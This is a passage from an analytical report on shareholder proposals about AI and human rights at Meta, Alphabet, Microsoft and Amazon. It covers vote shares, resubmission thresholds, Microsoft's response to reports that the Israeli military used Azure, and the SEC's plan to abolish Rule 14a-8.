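Azzad's proposal has the most relevant title in the table, but its text doesn't mention AI. Azzad asked for a report on how well Meta's due diligence prevents content moderation failures that worsen mass human rights violations, with an emphasis on Gaza. Software does much of Meta's moderation, so a thorough report would probably have had to discuss AI. But the 4.2 percent support the proposal won is poor evidence of shareholders' views on due diligence for AI. The chatbot proposal at the same meeting is better evidence. It requested an assessment of how Meta collects people's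 conversations with its chatbots to personalise ads and content, and won 6.6 percent.

Meta's board gave Azzad a fuller answer than Alphabet's board gave Zevin. It cited the company's human rights policy, annual reports and case studies of crises in Ethiopia, Myanmar and elsewhere. Meta had also commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess its conduct in Israel and Palestine during the fighting of May 2021, then published the recommendations and several progress updates, the last in December 2025.

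Azzad replied that the BSR study proved its point. BSR had found that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, among other rights, and Azzad saw little evidence that Meta had acted on many of the recommendations. Azzad cited Human Rights Watch, which documented more than 1,000 cases in October and November 2023 in which peaceful content was removed or otherwise suppressed, nearly all of it supporting Palestine. Those cases are evidence of Meta's conduct after the assessment, and listing published reports can't rebut them. They don't show how common wrongful removals were.

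Meta has done serious human rights due diligence on one conflict, but its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, criticised it in April 2025 for loosening its moderation policies hastily and without public information on any prior due diligence. The filers of another proposal noted this criticism in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

### How founders' votes keep proposals off later ballots

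Founders' votes also count towards the 5, 15 and 25 percent thresholds that protect a proposal from exclusion in later years. If the founders vote against, and turnout matches 2026, the filers need far more support from everyone else:

| Earlier votes on the subject | Official threshold | Support needed from other shareholders at Meta | At Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 16% | 13% |
| Two | 15% | 49% | 38% |
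| Three or more | 25% | 81% | 64% |

The advertising proposal fits this pattern at both companies. At Meta it won 23.8 percent of the vote in 2022, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, then 17.0 percent in 2023, which cleared the 15 percent threshold for it to return. In 2024, the third vote, it won 14.5 percent, according to PRI's *Human rights impact assessment on AI systems driving targeted advertising at Meta*. This was below the new threshold of 25 percent, and the proposal was not on Meta's 2025 ballot.

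The proposal reached Alphabet a year later. It won 18.0, 18.6 and about 14 percent of the vote in three consecutive years, but was not on the 2026 ballot. Without the founders' votes, it would have received more than 25 percent at both companies. The conflict-area proposal, also absent in 2026, had fallen half a point short of its 5 percent threshold, which it would have comfortably exceeded without the founders' votes.

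This shows only that Alphabet could have refused both proposals. Glass Lewis counted just one exclusion notice from Alphabet in 2026, so the company probably didn't formally exclude both. It seems more likely that at least one set of filers saw the threshold and gave up on its proposal. SHARE, for example, switched from advertising to board oversight, and it couldn't submit both because each filer is limited to one proposal. Zevin's privacy proposal still let shareholders vote on much of the conflict-area subject.

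The thresholds therefore seem to explain the missing advertising proposal well, but the conflict-area proposal only partly. If the current rule stays in place, Alphabet can refuse the advertising request until 2029, and Meta can refuse Azzad's until 2030.

### Why average support fell

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Shareholders may have become less willing to support the same requests, or filers may have started making less popular ones. The best way to distinguish these explanations is to look at resubmitted proposals.

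Between 2024 and 2025, support for Alphabet's advertising assessment fell by about a quarter. If every proposal had lost a quarter of its support, average support would have dropped to about 16 percent, so the rest of the fall probably came from a different mix of proposals. This is a guess based on one repeated proposal, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact split.

In 2026, support for the AI data proposal barely changed, going from 12.4 to 12.3 percent at Alphabet and from 9.9 to 10.2 percent at Meta. A proposal about data centres and climate targets fell from 20.1 to 18.4 percent at Amazon. A request for a workers' advisory council on AI won 0.001 percent at Amazon, and one about AI's water use won 1.5 percent at Alphabet. Ten AI proposals from that season, including these two, give the 7.6 percent average. Without the two, the average would be about 9.4 percent, close to the 2025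 figure. The 2025 average may have included weak proposals too, but most of the latest drop seems to come from the mix of proposals.

Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, reported that the large investors BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had pulled back from supporting environmental and social proposals. BlackRock holds 2.5 percent of Alphabet's votes, so it could lower support for a proposal by almost three points if it switched from voting for it to voting against it. That is more than half of the fall in support for the advertising proposal in 2025, although Raimonde was writing about climate proposals and did not report how these firms voted on advertising.

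Support began falling before 2024. Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023) noted that nearly every repeated proposal at the three companies had lost a little support that year. The group attributed the losses to political pressure on investors, and suspected that companies were also urging shareholders to abstain. Abstentions on Alphabet's advertising proposal were about five times as high in 2023 as in 2024, but they can't explain much of the decline. If every abstaining shareholder had voted for the proposal in 2023, support would have been 19 percent instead of 18.

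## Microsoft and Amazon: customers' use of AI, and proposals kept off the ballot

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has a founder who can outvote the other shareholders, so their official results need no adjustment. Microsoft's due diligence proposal won 26.34 percent in December 2025, well above the closest equivalents at Meta and Alphabet, which won about 14 and 11 percent excluding the founders' votes. Microsoft's filers had an advantage because, ten weeks before the vote, the company had switched off some services to the Israeli military over how the military was using them.

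### Microsoft's earlier votes

Shareholders had already obtained one human rights study from Microsoft, the assessment of law enforcement technology that WBA singled out. The law firm Foley Hoag conducted it, and Microsoft published it in June 2023. Foley Hoag found no direct evidence that Microsoft's products had caused or contributed to harm, but it found that Microsoft's teams did not typically follow a formal process for spotting human rights risks. It recommended that the company consider assessing its business with military agencies. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a 2025 briefing by the filers of the due diligence proposal, states that Microsoft never publicly confirmed that it had done so.

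In 2024, a proposal on how Microsoft obtains and uses data for AI won more than 36 percent of the vote, and one on data centres in countries with poor human rights records won about a third. A year later, support fell to 13.36 percent for the AI data proposal and 27.48 percent for the data centre proposal.

The board's reply in Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) suggests two possible reasons for the sharp fall in support. EU law had just begun to require a public summary of the content used to train AI models, so some investors may have thought the proposal redundant. Microsoft had also approached investors holding over 35 percent of its shares to discuss the subject. Because the subject has had at least two recent votes and the latest drew only 13.36 percent support, Microsoft can refuse the proposal until 2029.

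The data centre proposal focused on Saudi Arabia, where the filers feared that local law would give the authorities access to people's data. They complained that Microsoft had shown no evidence of a human rights impact assessment. The board replied that Microsoft had carried out an assessment with an independent expert. The board described the limits Microsoft sets in risky countries, such as withholding facial recognition or serving only businesses, but didn't specify which apply in Saudi Arabia.

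The board also wrote that it had "significantly enhanced" its explanations each year that shareholders refiled this proposal. A board has little reason to credit a proposal it opposes, so this is fairly good evidence that repeated filing led Microsoft to disclose more. However, the reply contains no findings from the Saudi assessment.

### The case for and against the due diligence proposal

The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, was the lead filer of the due diligence proposal. It and its co-filers wanted a report on how effectively Microsoft's due diligence prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. The benchmarks mostly don't measure such results.

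The filers' main example was Gaza. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) had announced that an internal review and an unnamed outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military used Microsoft's technology to harm people or broke the company's terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged in the same statement that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers. The filers also cited Chinese start-ups that had gone through a Microsoft training programme and later worked with the police in Xinjiang. They warned investors about boycotts, lawsuits and opposition from employees.

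The board answered that Microsoft was already doing what was proposed. It cited regular impact assessments, contract terms that ban misuse, annual human rights reports, and audits by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that checks technology companies' commitments on privacy and free expression. The board also said that the Chinese companies were no longer customers.

Most of this describes the process without showing whether it works. The board also cited a second outside review of the Israeli contracts, but that review had found misuse that the company's ordinary processes and its first review had both missed.

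The investor group JLens and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, opposed the proposal for a different reason. ADL called it discriminatory and said it was designed to target Israel. The supporting statement gives Gaza much more space than China, but the resolution covers customers everywhere.

Glass Lewis recommended voting against the proposal, while another voting adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services, recommended voting for it. NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said in its published voting intentions that it supported the data centre proposal because Microsoft's disclosure did not meet the fund's needs. It opposed the due diligence proposal because it saw no significant gaps in how Microsoft manages or reports the risk. NBIM gave the same explanation for opposing four other proposals, so we can't tell what it made of the evidence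 about Gaza.

By Microsoft's count, the data centre proposal received about 70 million more votes and 44 million fewer abstentions than the due diligence proposal. A few large investors voting as Norway's fund did could account for the whole difference.

### Why Microsoft disabled the services

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The Guardian and the Associated Press report that the Israeli military relied on Microsoft's technology during the war in Gaza |
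| 15 May 2025 | Microsoft announces that its first review found no evidence of harm |
| 1 July 2025 | 59 shareholders file the due diligence proposal |
| 6 August 2025 | The Guardian and two partner outlets report on phone surveillance by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit |
| 15 August 2025 | Microsoft announces a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling |
| 25 September 2025 | Microsoft announces that it is disabling some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services |
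| 5 November 2025 | Microsoft announces a new reporting channel for employees and stronger checks before it signs contracts |
| 5 December 2025 | The proposal wins 26.34 percent |
| 4 June 2026 | Microsoft publishes a summary of the second review |

The vote can't have caused the September decision, because it came afterwards. The filing could have contributed, because the filers date it to 1 July. That date is much more plausible than ADL's date of 21 October, which would put the filing after the decision, because the proposal discusses Microsoft's May statement but not the Guardian's August report. 21 October is the date of the proxy statement.

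The Guardian's report is a better explanation for Microsoft's second review than the shareholders' proposal, which contained nothing as specific. According to the filers' briefing, the reporters alleged that Unit 8200 had stored roughly 200 million hours of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and that the military used the recordings to help choose targets. Microsoft announced the review nine days after the report and attributed it to these "additional and precise allegations".

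Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited the Guardian with information that he said Microsoft could not obtain itself because of its privacy commitments to customers. That explanation is only partly convincing, because Covington confirmed parts of the story from Microsoft's own business records, without opening any of the ministry's files. The first review could probably have found some of the same evidence.

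Disabling the services ended Microsoft's part in this use of its cloud but may have done little for the people on the calls. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. Microsoft still sells the ministry other cloud and AI services, including translation.

Employees probably had some influence too. In its May statement, Microsoft said it was responding to concerns from employees and the public, and didn't mention shareholders. In August 2025, workers, former workers and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's Redmond headquarters. A year later, organisers were still calling on the company to cut ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

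Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests that year. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting the refiled proposal, says the firings appear retaliatory and may deter people from reporting harm. The new reporting channel accepts anonymous concerns with a promise of no retaliation, but employees who remember the firings may not trust it.

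### What Microsoft changed afterwards

The June 2026 summary lists five areas of follow-up work:

- stronger reviews before Microsoft signs contracts related to national security
- a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US
- periodic reviews of its policies as circumstances change, including what should trigger extra due diligence in conflict areas
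- more guidance for employees on acceptable use of its products
- more ways for employees to raise concerns.

The new contract reviews could matter a great deal, but Microsoft gives few dates and no measure outsiders could use to judge whether the reviews work.

Microsoft had announced the reporting channel and the stronger contract reviews a month before the 2025 vote. It sent shareholders a copy in *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) because the announcement concerned the subject of the due diligence proposal. The timing suggests that the coming vote may have sped up these steps. But Smith had promised employees in September that he would share further lessons, so Microsoft might well have announced the same steps without a vote.

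Microsoft also told shareholders before the vote that it would make Covington's recommendations public. The summary falls short of that promise because it combines Covington's suggestions with Microsoft's own ideas without showing which are which.

The filers object that the summary doesn't explain the investigation's methods, establish whether the military used the recordings to choose targets, or mention remedy. The first complaint is a little unfair, since Microsoft says investigators relied on its business records. The complaint about remedy is stronger. Microsoft describes its relationship with the ministry as "a standard commercial relationship", which would mean it was directly linked to the harm but didn't contribute to it. But the Guardian alleged that some Microsoft engineers knew the data included raw intelligence. If that is true, Microsoft may have contributed to the harm and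 should help provide a remedy.

Microsoft commissioned a human rights impact assessment of generative AI from outside experts, alongside a company-wide study that began in August 2024. It has published an executive summary of the assessment. Its proxy statement mentions input from stakeholders, but neither the statement nor the June summary specifies which products or groups of people the assessment covers. Even an excellent study of generative AI could easily have missed Unit 8200's recordings, because storing phone calls doesn't require generative AI.

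### The 2026 proposal

The filers were not satisfied and submitted the proposal again. The new group of 56 shareholders holds more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from about $80 million in 2025, but this is still a tiny fraction of the company.

The new text, published by the Catholic social justice group IPJC (2026), adds concerns about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Microsoft's partnership with Palantir. Microsoft has said it does not believe ICE uses its cloud for mass surveillance, but employees have filed internal ethics reports about the issue. These additions make it harder to argue that the proposal is only about Israel.

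The vote is due on 8 December 2026. Under the current rule, the proposal needs 15 percent support this time to be sure of a place on a later ballot.

### Amazon and the end of SEC reviews

Amazon also sells cloud and AI services to governments, and its shareholders have filed proposals for years about customer due diligence and Rekognition, its facial recognition service. Unlike Microsoft, Amazon regularly tries to keep proposals of various kinds off the ballot.

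Until recently, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff say they won't recommend enforcement action if the company leaves the proposal out. The letters were informal, but the process gave small shareholders a neutral review of the dispute for free.

In 2025, Microsoft excluded one shareholder proposal after SEC staff agreed that its filer had not met the ownership requirement. Microsoft also asked the staff to agree that another proposal had arrived late, but a government shutdown stopped them from answering. It withdrew the request and excluded the proposal anyway, on the grounds that the staff had accepted similar arguments before.

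In November 2025 the staff stopped reviewing most exclusion requests, and in August 2026 they withdrew from the rest. Glass Lewis compared what happened at Amazon's annual meetings before and after the November change:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals Amazon tried to exclude | 12 | 7 |
| SEC staff agreed with Amazon | 5 | No review |
| Filers withdrew | 3 | Not reported |
| Reached a vote anyway | 4 | 0 |

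Glass Lewis concludes that the lack of review had a significant effect on Amazon's ballot. The numbers are small but support that conclusion. If each of the seven proposals had had the same one-in-three chance of reaching a vote as those Amazon challenged in 2025, the chance that none would reach one would have been only about 6 percent. Another possible explanation is that Amazon challenged only the weakest proposals in 2026, since it challenged fewer of them.

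Glass Lewis doesn't name the seven, so its figures don't show whether Amazon excluded a human rights proposal about AI. A shareholder can still sue to challenge an exclusion, but few people with $2,000 of shares would pay for a lawsuit over a request for a report.

### The plan to abolish Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether it has to include a shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement.

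The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that Rule 14a-8 exceeds the powers Congress gave the SEC, and that many of the original justifications for the rule have not held up or are less compelling today. It also objects that the rule forces the SEC to make judgements about state law, and has discouraged states and companies from developing their own arrangements. The objection about state law is weaker now that SEC staff no longer review exclusions, but the argument about the SEC's powers doesn't depend on who reviews them.

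The practical problem for investors is cost. Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at a meeting where state law allows it, but might have to pay to send it to the other shareholders. A religious order would find it much harder to afford contacting millions of investors than writing 500 words for Microsoft's proxy statement.

The SEC also wants to give companies more freedom to vote on behalf of shareholders who return their proxy cards on proposals that are raised at the meeting but not included in the company's proxy materials. Shareholders could opt out, but management could use the votes of those who didn't to defeat the proposal.

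The public has 60 days to comment after the plan is published in the Federal Register, and the current rule stays in force unless the SEC adopts a final version. The plan has opponents on both the left and the right. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that also files the AI data proposals at Alphabet and Meta, has asked several companies to preserve shareholders' access to the ballot whatever the SEC does.

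Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Microsoft agreed to this in a settlement with the group, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026), so shareholders never had to vote on it. If the agreement covers the December 2027 meeting, the due diligence filers could get a third vote at Microsoft even without Rule 14a-8.
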